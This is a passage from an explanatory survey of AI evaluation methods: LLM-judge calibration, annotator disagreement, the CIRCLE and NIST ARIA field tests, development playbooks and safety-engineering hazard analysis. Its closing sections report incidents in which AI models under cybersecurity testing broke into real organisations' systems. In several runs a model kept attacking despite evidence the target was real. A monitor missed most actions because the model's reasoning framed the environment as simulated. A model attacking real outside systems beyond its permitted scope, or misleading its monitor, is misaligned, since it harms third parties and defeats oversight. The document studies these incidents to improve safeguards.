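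This recovers the 1%, but only because the example gives the error rates exactly. In practice, evaluators have to estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. Small errors in these estimates can greatly change the corrected rate when the thing being measured is rare. If the evaluators put the specificity at 96% instead of 95%, the corrected rate more than doubles to 2.2%. If they put it at 94%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero, which is impossible.

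Evaluators may do better to use human labels alone, without the judge. If people label 1,000 randomly chosen outputs, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.6 percentage points. If the evaluators instead use those 1,000 labels to calibrate the judge and then run it on an unlimited number of outputs, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of about ±1.6 points. The judge does better when the true rate is closer to half and the judge's error rates are lower. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues assessed on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, beat human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini did beat them on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

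The judge can still help people find examples. About 15% of the outputs it flags are demeaning, compared with 1% of all outputs, so people who read only the flagged outputs will find far more examples per hour. However, they will not see the tenth of demeaning outputs that the judge fails to flag.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new outputs as on the calibration set. This is doubtful when comparing two systems. A second chatbot might also produce demeaning text 1% of the time but discuss disability more often, so that the judge's specificity falls to 90%. The judge would then flag 10.8% of its outputs. Correcting that figure with the first chatbot's error rates would give 6.8%, almost seven times the true rate.

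Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found errors of this kind in real data. He compared two models on exam questions, and both judges were much less reliable on one model's biology answers than on the other's. Applying the same error rates to both models in biology produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's reliability separately for each model before comparing them, which requires some of the labelling that the judge was meant to save.

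*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a judge that detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If such a judge flags nothing, the resulting rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have also checked some of the cases.

### When the annotators disagree

All of this treats the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues say they assume that people don't disagree, or that some agreed procedure has resolved any disagreement. Neither is likely with demeaning text. Corvi and colleagues count praise for a group's bravery in adversity as demeaning because it reduces people to one trait, but many annotators would read it as a compliment.

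*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how the usual practice hides that more than one answer can be reasonable. Annotators normally have to answer yes or no, even if they think both answers are reasonable, and a majority vote then turns their picks into a single "correct" label. Guerdan and colleagues instead let raters select every answer they consider reasonable. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity in online comments, the judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

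Annotators' ratings can also differ by demographic group. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found significant differences in ratings of offensiveness and politeness, with the widest between age groups. An average over all annotators would then depend partly on how many older people the evaluators recruited.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, propose a test of whether a model can stand in for a human annotator. They take three human labels for each item, replace one with the model's label, and check whether agreement among the three falls by more than a small margin. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings, and none passed on a hate speech dataset. On DICES-350, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when each used its best prompt. Omar and colleagues then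 repeated the test within 13 demographic groups, and three of the four failed among Latinx annotators.

A pass shows only that the model agrees with the annotators about as well as a typical annotator does. If the annotators share a blind spot, a model with the same blind spot will pass. The result for Latinx annotators also depends on a record of who the annotators were, which not every dataset includes.

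### Objections and costs

Wallach and colleagues answer six objections they have heard in conversation. Their most convincing answer is to people who say they already validate their instruments with labelled datasets. The annotators had some definition in mind when they produced the labels, so agreement with the labels cannot show that the definition was a good one.

Others object that AI evaluation is not social science. The reply is that people use these systems for subjective, human tasks. That applies to demeaning text, but less to software that either runs or crashes. The framework can still be useful for technical subjects. Wallach and colleagues cite evidence that some scores for mathematical reasoning correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in the training data, which is a failure of discriminant validity. A computer-checked proof needs much less of the framework, at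 least if the only question is whether the proof is correct.

The paper responds to the objection that current evaluations "kind of work" by pointing out that experts widely recognise serious flaws and that the field already wants standards. This shows a need for something better, but not that the paper's framework meets it. The paper contains no experiment in which evaluators who used the framework made better decisions than those who did not. It also concedes that better measurement does not automatically lead to better policy.

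Wallach and colleagues' replies to objections about effort are their weakest. They say the framework should not be "a heavy lift" for people who already think about their assumptions, and that those without the time or budget need not consult social scientists, though doing so is probably wise. They agree that persuading the whole field will take a lot of work, and point out that computing has benefited before from separating what a system should do from how it does it. But several of the same researchers later called writing a definition "cognitively demanding and resource-intensive" in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026).

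Agarwal and colleagues tested whether AI could reduce the work of defining abstract concepts. They had OpenAI's o3 write structured definitions of hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, and compared them with definitions taken from published research. One expert per concept scored the results out of five, spending about 15 hours on it. For digital empathy, a definition from a single prompt scored 4 for clarity, while the published one scored 2. For hate-based rhetoric, every version scored 1. These scores are only a rough indication, because each concept had one expert and the experts were also co-authors. AI may be able to produce a useful first draft, but someone still has to spend hours checking it.

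Skipping the work of measurement also has drawbacks. At the National Academies workshop, Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology described a New York City law that requires automated hiring tools to be audited for bias by race, ethnicity and sex. When advocates asked why the audits did not cover disability, they were told that discrimination against disabled people would be too hard to measure.

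Some disputes over definitions would remain even with more money. Hate speech can mean speech that promotes violence, or speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing in society. A system could do well under one definition and badly under the other, even if both measurements were accurate. The framework helps people see that they disagree about the definition, but it does not provide a basis for choosing one. In practice, whoever pays for the evaluation will often choose.

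Evaluators can at least report a result for each serious definition of demeaning language. To compare two chatbots, for example, they could count demeaning text once with "inspirational" on the list of demeaning words and once without it. If the same chatbot does better both times, people choosing between the two do not need to settle whether the word is demeaning. If the ranking changes, their choice depends on whether they think it is.

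## How is an AI system tested with the people who will use it?

Evaluators ask the people in a setting what worries them about an AI system, decide what behaviour would show that the worry is justified, and look for that behaviour while people do realistic tasks. They need to observe people as well as ask them, because people often misjudge their own behaviour. Developers in a METR study, for example, thought AI had made them faster when it had not. The results are also hard to combine, and in a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the overall scores depended heavily on the rule for adding up the answers.

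### Planning a test of a school chatbot

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) divides the work into six stages. Each stage produces a document that the next one starts from, so a reader can trace a final number back to the concern that prompted it.

| Stage | Work | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Ask people in the setting what they expect and fear | Context brief |
| Identify | Choose methods, scenarios and participants | Evaluation design plan |
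| Represent | Run the trials | Evaluation execution plan |
| Compare | Connect the observations to the original worry | Findings synthesis report |
| Learn | Discuss the results with the people who must act on them | Stakeholder insights brief |
| Extend | Keep measuring after the test | Continuous monitoring plan |

One example is a classroom chatbot. School leaders, teachers and the local community fear that teachers and students will let it make decisions they should make themselves. The evaluators call this construct over-reliance. They also write down what the chatbot is for, which rules apply to it and who would be harmed if it went wrong. An AI model can search curricula and school policies for points that nobody raised.

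As with demeaning language, the evaluators then have to turn a broad idea into something they can count. They narrow over-reliance to changes in how teachers review the chatbot's material, and then to how often a teacher checks the chatbot's quizzes against the required learning outcomes. The evidence comes from chatbot transcripts, students' quiz results and records of what the teacher did next.

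Teachers who review fewer quizzes are not necessarily relying on the chatbot too much, though counting reviews is a sensible start. Suppose teachers choose which quizzes to review at random and catch every fault in those they review. In September, 20% of the chatbot's quizzes are faulty and teachers review 80% of all quizzes, so four faulty quizzes in every 100 reach students. By June the chatbot has improved, so only 5% of its quizzes are faulty, and teachers review 40%. Three faulty quizzes in every 100 now reach students, even though teachers review half as often.

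The evaluators therefore need to know how many faults teachers miss. They can test this in a proxy scenario, a safer situation that stands in for the real one. For example, teachers on a training day could prepare lessons from quizzes that contain planted errors and that no student will see. However, teachers might be more careful on a training day than on a busy Sunday evening.

Schwartz and colleagues want the trials to include many kinds of people, including some who do not use AI. Non-users rarely volunteer, so evaluators may have to give their answers extra weight. If 40% of a district's teachers never use AI but only ten of 100 volunteers are non-users, each of the ten should count as four people and each of the other 90 as two-thirds of a person. The weighted average matches the district's mix of teachers, but one unusual answer among the ten can change it a lot.

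Before the trials, participants give informed consent and learn how to use the chatbot safely, including its known failures. This protects them, but it could also hide the over-reliance that the school wants to measure, because a teacher who has just heard about the chatbot's typical mistakes will probably look for them. If other teachers will get the chatbot without this training, the trials may understate how much they will over-rely on it.

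The design should also include comparison classrooms. A school that only compares September with June cannot tell whether a change came from the chatbot, a new timetable or a new head teacher. Assigning classrooms at random gives the clearest comparison, and medical researchers have the most experience with such trials.

After the analysis, the evaluators discuss the results with teachers and school leaders, who may know of explanations that outsiders would miss. Monitoring then continues at the district, school, classroom and individual levels. Schwartz and colleagues want the monitoring to collect as little personal data as possible, so that it does not turn into surveillance of teachers.

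CIRCLE's value as a plan for evaluating AI is still largely untested. The school chatbot is an illustration, and Schwartz and colleagues do not report an evaluation that went through all six stages. They acknowledge that the process is slower and more expensive than running automated tests, and that many teams could not sustain it alone. To address this, they propose sharing methods, tools and ready-made definitions of constructs. That would help most with the early stages, since a second school could reuse a definition of over-reliance but would still have to recruit its own teachers.

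### Interviews, observation, diaries and repeated surveys

Interviews are a good way to learn why people do what they do. A written policy may require teachers to check every quiz, but an interviewer might learn that teachers skip the check for their strongest class because those students enjoy finding the mistakes. Schwartz and colleagues call such unwritten know-how tacit knowledge, and recommend interviews, workshops and mapping work processes to uncover it.

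People also misremember, and they tend to give answers that make them look conscientious, especially if they think their employer will hear them. A workshop collects many views in an afternoon, but a new teacher may not want to admit in front of the head that they use quizzes without reading them first. An interviewer can reduce these errors by asking about a recent case, such as the last quiz the teacher used, rather than about what they usually do.

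Watching people use an AI system can reveal habits they would not think to mention. *How AI evaluation works in practice* (Fuletra and You, 2026) draws on interviews with organisations that build or use AI tools for social purposes. One of them, Dalberg Data Insights, learned most from the moments when users hesitated, corrected the output by hand, invented a workaround or gave up. A teacher who copies every quiz into a separate document before using it, for example, may be working around a missing feature but would probably not report this as a problem.

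The main difficulty with observation is that people behave differently when watched. Observers can also usually cover only a few people on a few days, and they have to interpret what they see. A teacher who looks at a quiz for ten seconds may be checking it or waiting for the page to load. Two observers can code the same session separately to see how often they disagree, and they can ask the teacher afterwards what was going on.

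In a diary study, participants write short notes over days or weeks, each soon after the event it describes. Diaries can capture events that an observer would miss, such as a teacher writing a quiz at home late at night, and they depend less on memory than an interview at the end of term does. But people forget entries, or fill in a whole week on Friday. Busy teachers are the most likely to skip entries, and they may also be the most likely to use a quiz without reading it first, so the gaps are not random. Keeping a diary may also remind teachers to check the quizzes.

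In a repeated survey, evaluators ask the same people the same questions at intervals to see how attitudes change. The main weakness is that people drop out. Suppose 60 of 100 teachers like the chatbot in September. If 30 of the other 40 stop answering by June, the share of respondents who like it rises to 86% without anyone changing their mind. Evaluators should therefore compare the September answers of those who stayed with the September answers of those who left. Respondents' standards can also shift, so a teacher who says "I check carefully" in June may mean a quicker check than in September.

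Survey results also depend on who answers. Companies often estimate the return on their AI spending by surveying executives. Schwartz and colleagues think the executives' answers are more likely to reflect expectations and corporate messaging than changes in daily work.

These methods are most useful together because they tend to go wrong in different ways. If teachers say they review every quiz but observers see them review half, the school learns about the teachers' self-image as well as their behaviour. Usage records can help settle such conflicts, but they cover only what happened inside the product.

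### The ARIA pilot

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement standards for the US government, has tried to combine several kinds of testing in a programme called ARIA. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the programme's pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven AI applications, all used by typing messages.

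The pilot had three scenarios, and Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) explain in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that each stands in for a more serious risk. In TV Spoilers, an application had to discuss a series without revealing what happens after a given episode. The spoilers stood in for dangerous information, such as how to obtain hazardous biological materials. In Meal Planner, the application had to suggest food that suited a person's diet and preferences, which represented the risk that a system performs worse for some groups of people. In Pathfinder, it had to give accurate travel advice, which represented the risk of confident false statements.

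NIST tested the applications in three ways:

- **Model testing** used a fixed script. The meal script had eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, which added requirements such as a nut allergy, a $50 budget and coeliac disease.
- **Red teaming** asked people to make the application break its rules, for instance by getting it to describe a drive from San Diego to Honolulu. Withholding permitted information also counted as breaking the rules, so an application could not do well by refusing everything.
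- **Field testing** asked people to plan a meal or trip of their own, or to ask about a series of their choice. They could send as many messages as they liked, and then filled in a questionnaire.

NIST (2025) lists 1,582 annotations of 508 dialogues by seven trained annotators. They judged, among other things, whether an application had broken its rules and whether its information was up to date. Although the dialogues covered everyday subjects such as television plots and hamburgers, the annotators said they could not tell in 111 of their 741 answers (about 15%) to the question about broken rules.

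### How NIST calculated the risk scores

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring method, called a measurement tree. Individual answers are at the bottom, and each level above summarises the one below. NIST converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. The top score is meant to reflect the risk that an application does not reliably do what its users need.

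NIST published example scores for three of the applications. The bottom row of the table below shows the field score recalculated from only the five questions that annotators also answered in model testing.

| | A (travel) | B (TV) | C (meals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall risk score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
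| Field testing, shared questions only | 2.13 | 2.88 | 2.84 |

For Application A, annotators answered five questions about the model-testing dialogues. They covered basic functioning, the quality of the responses, broken rules, out-of-date information and another aspect of usefulness. The model-testing score is the average:

(0 + 0 + 3.00 + 0 + 0.62) ÷ 5 = 0.72

In red teaming and field testing, NIST also had the testers' own ratings. It averaged these with the annotators' scores:

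red teaming = (3.52 from annotators + 2.24 from testers) ÷ 2 = 2.88

field testing = (3.06 from annotators + 1.67 from testers) ÷ 2 = 2.36

The overall score is the highest of the three results:

maximum of 0.72, 2.88 and 2.36 = 2.88

Greenberg and colleagues confirm that NIST took the maximum at the top level and averages below it, with medians for some of the field-testing data. The published figures include five questionnaire scores from Application A's field testers, three of 1.67 and two of 3.33. NIST used the median, 1.67, where the average would have been 2.33.

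Using the median instead of the average changed the overall result for Application B. Its field testers' scores were 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0, with a median of 5.00 and an average of 3.33. With the average, the field score would have been 3.46 instead of 4.29. Red teaming would then have had the highest score of the three, and the overall score would have been 3.55. Readers can't see this effect from the overall score alone, but they can check it if they have the full tree.

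Taking the maximum prevents good results in one kind of testing from hiding bad results in another. If NIST had averaged Application A's three scores, its overall risk score would have been 1.99, well below its red-teaming score. The disadvantage is that adding another kind of testing can raise the overall score but never lower it. When samples are small, the highest score may be high partly by chance.

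### Why field testing and model testing disagreed

Application B scored as riskier in the field (4.29) than in model testing (2.29), but this does not mean that it revealed more spoilers to ordinary users. Annotators' scores for broken rules were lower in the field (3.26) than in model testing (5.00), and the field testers' own score for seeing spoilers was 0, the lowest possible. Their ratings for how helpful, complete and satisfying the answers were all fell exactly in the middle of the scale.

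The two kinds of testing also used different questions. In field testing, annotators scored superfluous information, which averaged about 7.4 for all three applications. Because the results were so similar, this question reveals little about any one application, but it raises every field score. On the five shared questions, Application B scored 2.88 in the field and 2.29 in model testing, so most of the apparent difference disappears.

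Application C's score still differs between the two settings, at 6.30 in model testing and 2.84 in the field on the same five questions. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three reasons: the users missed problems that annotators noticed, the application handled scripted prompts badly, or the script did not resemble real meal planning. The last seems plausible, because few people planning a barbecue would mention a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a preference for raw food in one conversation. Greenberg and colleagues also warn that the high scores came from small samples.

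Further tests could distinguish between these explanations. Annotators could score the field dialogues without seeing the users' ratings, which would show what users had missed. Evaluators could also give people the scripted requirements and let them ask in their own words. If the application then did well, the fixed wording was probably the problem.

### Limits of the pilot

The user ratings for these three applications came from only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and the scores have no reported margins of error. Replacing a few testers might have changed the results. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues planned the pilot to be much smaller than the first full evaluation.

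The tasks were also low-stakes. A spoiler annoys people, while a bad recipe could put someone with a nut allergy in hospital. People might check advice more carefully when a mistake could hurt them. It is also unclear how well the stand-ins work. An application that keeps the ending of *Friends* secret may not protect dangerous information equally well, because its developers may have used different safeguards for the two. NIST would need to test some applications on both to find out.

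NIST chose which questions would count towards the risk score only after testing ended, and plans to choose them at the design stage in future. Five of the 13 rated questions in the field questionnaire counted. NIST also asked testers whether they trusted the application and felt they could rely on it, but did not count either answer. Leaving them out is reasonable for a score about whether an application works, but a school worried about over-reliance would need to look at those answers separately.

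The scores in the table can't be used to rank the applications, because each application did a different task. For two systems evaluated with the same tree, Greenberg and colleagues count one as no riskier than the other only if its score is equal or lower at every point in the tree. If one chatbot is better at resisting attacks and the other at satisfying users, the rule does not rank them. This rule is more cautious than comparing overall scores, but it ignores margins of error.

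Mark Przybocki, who leads NIST's information access division, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often not enough to describe an AI system. ARIA's results, which do not certify a system, are most useful as a list of things to investigate, such as Application C's trouble with the script.

NIST has continued this work. Its publications list includes a September 2026 planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. NIST (2026) also asked for comments on TEVV-Athlon, a draft framework that UMBC (2026) describes as a four-stage method for designing evaluations around an organisation's risks and goals.

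### A playbook for development organisations

NIST tested applications that other organisations had built, but a small charity with a health chatbot usually has to test its own, often while still building it. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, worked with the Agency Fund and the research organisation IDinsight on a playbook for such organisations in low- and middle-income countries. *About this playbook* sets out four levels of evaluation, shown here with possible measures for an AI tutor.

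| Level | Question | Possible measure for an AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the AI system perform as intended? | Share of explanations that are correct |
| Product | Does the product engage and keep its users? | How often students write to the tutor |
| User | Does it change what users think, feel, know or do? | Whether students try a problem before asking for help |
| Impact | Do people with access to it end up better off? | Mathematics results at the end of the year |

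The levels build on one another. People are unlikely to keep using a tool that does not work, and a tool they stop using is unlikely to improve their lives. This can help explain disappointing results. In the Tennessee trial of Khanmigo, for example, gains were small and students seldom wrote to the tutor, which suggests a problem at the product level.

Continued use does not prove that the earlier levels are sound. Users may not notice that a tool is giving them bad advice, and students might keep using a tutor because it does their homework. A team that measured only engagement would count both tools as successes.

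The playbook also covers whether the product achieves its purpose, while the three layers of Weidinger and colleagues are mainly a way to find harms. This suits a funder deciding between a chatbot and more textbooks, but it could miss harm to people who never use the product. For example, a farming chatbot might help farmers with phones outcompete those without. A trial that compared only people offered the chatbot with people who were not might record this as a success.

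### How organisations use the levels

Fuletra and You found that organisations building these tools often start with whatever they think is most likely to make the project fail, rather than at the model level. RightWalk Foundation, which had an AI agent for a government apprenticeship website, first wanted to know whether it helped people navigate the site. Cliniva, a women's health provider, built a WhatsApp chatbot that worked reasonably well and took it straight to users for their reactions.

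Testing with users first can keep a team from perfecting something nobody wants. This approach is easier to justify for a website guide than for health advice, where even an early user could be harmed. Most teams also ran some checks on the model during user testing. A health chatbot should at least pass a basic safety test before anyone relies on it.

The product and user levels also proved hard to separate. When people stop using a chatbot, the reason could be a confusing screen, a wrong answer or a mistaken idea of what the chatbot was for. Pinky Promise, a reproductive health service, tracks whether users take their medication and whether their symptoms go away. These results depend on the quality of the advice, users' trust in it and the care they receive, so they show whether the service works but not which part needs fixing. Interviewing a few people who stopped taking their medication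 could help identify that part.

Teams in medicine and law relied on experts to judge the AI's output, even though this was slow and expensive. At Intelehealth, which provides telemedicine where doctors are scarce, physicians used to review most of the diagnoses and treatments the AI suggested. The organisation is now starting to use AI judges trained on those reviews. It also treats how much doctors edit or override the AI's suggestions as a sign of the system's quality and safety.

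The number of edits has the same weakness as the number of quizzes that teachers review. Doctors might edit less because the suggestions have improved, or because they have stopped reading them closely. Intelehealth could tell the difference by having other doctors review a random sample of the unedited suggestions.

Most teams measured impact indirectly, because health and livelihoods take years to change, and the software may be very different by then. Adalat AI, which builds tools for courts with large backlogs, uses productivity as a proxy for justice. Faster courts may well help people who have waited years for a hearing, but nobody could tell from productivity figures whether the AI had introduced errors into the court's records. METR's survey of technical workers suggested that AI can speed up people's work much more than it increases the work's value.

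A proxy is more convincing if a study has shown that it predicts the final outcome, but few such studies exist. The *AI Evidence Playbook* from J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, describes completed studies of AI's impact as scarce.

Organisations using the development playbook also wanted to see how others had applied it, according to the Center for Global Development's *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools*, which introduced a set of case studies in December 2026. Digital Green, whose FarmerChat advises farmers, is one of the organisations that have moved on to randomised trials. Ohlenburg and Gandhi hope the trials will show benefits, and argue that even a finding of no effect would be useful if the team could work out at which level the product had failed. To do that, Digital Green will need records from the earlier levels, such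 as whether the advice was correct and whether farmers followed it.

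## What do accident research and safety engineering teach about evaluating AI?

A system can cause harm even when every part of it passes its tests, so evaluators also have to examine how the parts, the people and their organisations work together. Safety engineers do this with hazard analysis, which works reasonably well on AI. Their testing regimes are harder to copy, because most assume that a product has a stated purpose and changes little after testing.

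### How accidents happen when nothing is broken

Suppose an election office moves a polling place and corrects its website within a day. A chatbot summarises the website accurately, but the company running it reuses each answer for up to a week to save money. The office, the model and the store of old answers all meet their specifications, yet a voter who asks two days after the move can still get the old address. A benchmark of the model's summaries would not reveal the problem, because the summary was correct when the model wrote it.

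Safety engineers treat safety as a property of the whole system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this view to AI. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a score for how well a model separates one class of cases from another. The title adapts Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a 1965 book that attacked the car industry for blaming crashes on drivers.

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers make a similar mistake when they treat good scores for accuracy, bias or alignment as proof of safety. They consider such tests necessary, but argue that a system that harms people is unsafe however well its model scores. Better performance can increase the harm, for example when more accurate image recognition makes surveillance more effective.

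Companies often have a person check the output of unreliable software. However, people who only supervise a machine tend to become complacent and lose track of what it is doing. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a woman with a bicycle. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the car had also failed to recognise her. If a company relies on a human checker, its evaluators should test the checker too, for instance by planting errors like those in the school quizzes.

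### The Boeing 737 MAX and a healthcare algorithm

Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX 8 airliner and, under business pressure, suppressed many of the related safety activities. The company told regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence of its safety. But the airliner's version differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences. Fatal crashes followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year.

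Boeing had evidence about the subsystem in a tanker and drew a conclusion about an airliner. More testing in the tanker would not have helped, because it could not show whether airline pilots would know what to do. An AI company would make the same mistake if it cited a model's record in customer service as evidence that the model was ready to give medical advice.

Kroll and colleagues' other case is a machine learning model that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers used the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Black patients in the US spend far less on healthcare than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs.

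Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one receives $8,000 of care a year and the other $6,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second patient as less in need. More accurate predictions cannot fix this, because the developers chose to predict cost instead of need. They missed the problem even though they were explicitly worried about bias.

Kroll and colleagues chose cases for their bad outcomes. Such cases can show how business pressure or a poor proxy leads to harm, but not how often, since many rushed projects presumably end without an accident.

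Ordinary machine learning practice can also overlook the setting in which a model is used. Dobbe and Wolters (2024), in *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, asked people who build and manage machine learning models in the financial industry to draw the steps of their work. The resulting map covered building, deploying and monitoring the model, but included little about the people affected or the decisions that the model's output fed into. They did this research in 2021 and 2022, before generative AI became widespread, so current practice may differ.

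### Leveson's hazard analysis

Older risk assessments often multiply the probabilities that individual parts will fail. If each of two safeguards misses one dangerous action in 100, the chance that both miss it is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

This is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. If whatever fools one also fools the other, the chance is one in 100.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson considers such probabilities unknowable and developed an approach that doesn't use them. She treats accidents as failures of control. People, organisations and machines act on one another, and each needs feedback about the results of its actions. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from the harm and works back to its possible causes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) stresses that an AI system can contribute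 to a hazard while operating exactly as its developers trained it to.

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests are a good case for applying the method. In July 2026, the company found that its models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during the tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Each test required a model to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve secret information. The prompt stated that the model was in a simulation and had no internet access. But it did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident to the original three, for a total of seven runs with four models.

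The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, which here include damage to organisations outside the test and exposure of their data. They also choose whose losses to include. A company that listed only its own might count an outsider's stolen data merely as a risk to its reputation.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. In these tests, the hazard was that a model with instructions to attack could reach computers outside the exercise. A hazard usually does no harm. In its first review, Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found six in which a model had broken into outside systems. Counting only break-ins would have made the tests look very safe. Reversing the hazard gives the safety requirement that a model with instructions to attack must not be able to reach computers outside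 the exercise.

The analysts then draw a diagram of who can act on whom and what feedback each receives. Irregular built the test environment. Anthropic wrote the prompt and ran the tests, and the model acted on the machines it could reach. Both companies could have learned what was happening from transcripts and network logs, but this feedback arrived very late. The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found it in July, after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted a search. The fourth happened in January and was discovered in August.

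*From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes an unsafe control action in five parts: who acts, what they do, the context, the hazard it leads to, and whether the danger lies in doing it, not doing it, or doing it at the wrong time. For example, the actor was Anthropic, and the action was telling the model that it had no internet access. The context was that the internet was open, and the hazard was that the model could mistake a real computer for part of the exercise and attack it. The danger lay in doing the action. Anthropic's reports do not use this format, but they contain enough information to describe several unsafe control actions this way.

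| Who | Action | Why it was unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Telling the model that it had no internet access | The internet was open |
| Anthropic and Irregular | Checking the network before the tests | Neither company checked carefully enough to find the open connection |
| Anthropic | Stopping a run | Nobody was watching in real time, and runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work |
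| Model | Continuing an attack | In several runs, the model continued despite evidence that the target was real |

Finally, the analysts ask why each unsafe action happened. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could search.

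Some causes dated from when Anthropic trained and chose its models. The company had made two versions of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that most concerned it. Only one was trained on tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The version without this training did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks that leaving out those tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

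Anthropic also checked whether a monitoring system it used elsewhere would have caught the incidents. In the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The model's judgement and the monitor were therefore not independent safeguards, and multiplying their failure rates would have greatly underestimated the risk.

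### What the analysis can and cannot find

The best outcome of a hazard analysis is a redesign that removes the hazard. Anthropic now asks partners who run evaluations to use a closed environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and to verify this before every evaluation. It also wants prompts to use an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim ("You do not have internet access"), because the instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network and makes the claim false.

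Filling in a table after an accident is much easier than predicting one. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) attempted prediction a month before Anthropic's first report. It analysed a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents, and listed as one hazard that safeguards might not match a model's actual capabilities. Anthropic later drew a similar lesson, writing that a test environment with only fictional targets can look low-risk until the model inside it becomes capable enough to be a threat.

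Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary of their system around the developer, so their diagram would have left out an outside testing partner like Irregular. Anthropic's security work had a similar gap. The company had spent months strengthening its internal defences but paid too little attention to evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments.

Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method to look for gaps in published safety policies. They found a named authority that could expand the use of a model before an audit, but none that could cut it back. A company may have given someone that job without saying so, but outsiders cannot check.

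They acknowledge that other analysts could draw a different diagram and find different hazards from the same sources. Kroll and colleagues say the method may also need changes for AI, because a model learns its behaviour from data, whereas engineers specify most machines in advance. They add that a very detailed analysis could lead an organisation to mistake a finished document for a safe system.

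### Three lessons from other fields

Hazard analysis helps evaluators decide what to test, but evaluation also requires good measurements and someone to make them. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws three lessons from fields such as transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals.

The first lesson is to measure real-world performance without waiting for accidents. Engineers simulate an aircraft's flight before anyone boards it, and drug companies test in stages to protect patients. But some harms appear only in use, so these fields also collect reports after release. Such reports helped to reveal heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. AI evaluation was still far from doing this when Weidinger, Raji and colleagues wrote. By December 2023, fewer than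 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it.

Accident research and safety engineering also teach evaluators to keep refining their measures. The car industry at first blamed accidents on drivers, and the response was driving lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. When deaths continued to rise, attention moved to whether the car protected its occupants in a crash. European rules later added the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. The same car could pass in one decade and fail in another because people had changed what they counted as "safe". Similarly, an AI developer might learn after release that users misunderstand code that runs correctly, and then add a test for readability.

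The third lesson is to build institutions that can pay for testing and enforce the results. A 1966 US law led to a national road safety agency, which tests vehicles and has overseen the recall of millions of defective ones. The agency estimates that vehicle safety improvements saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. This figure does not measure how many of those lives depended on the agency, since carmakers might have introduced some of the improvements anyway.

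The lessons are sensible, but most of the examples are successes. Civil aviation had strict tests and experienced regulators, and the 737 MAX still entered service. Besides tests and expertise, institutions have to obtain the right evidence and be willing to reject a company's argument.

### Microsoft's comparison of eight fields

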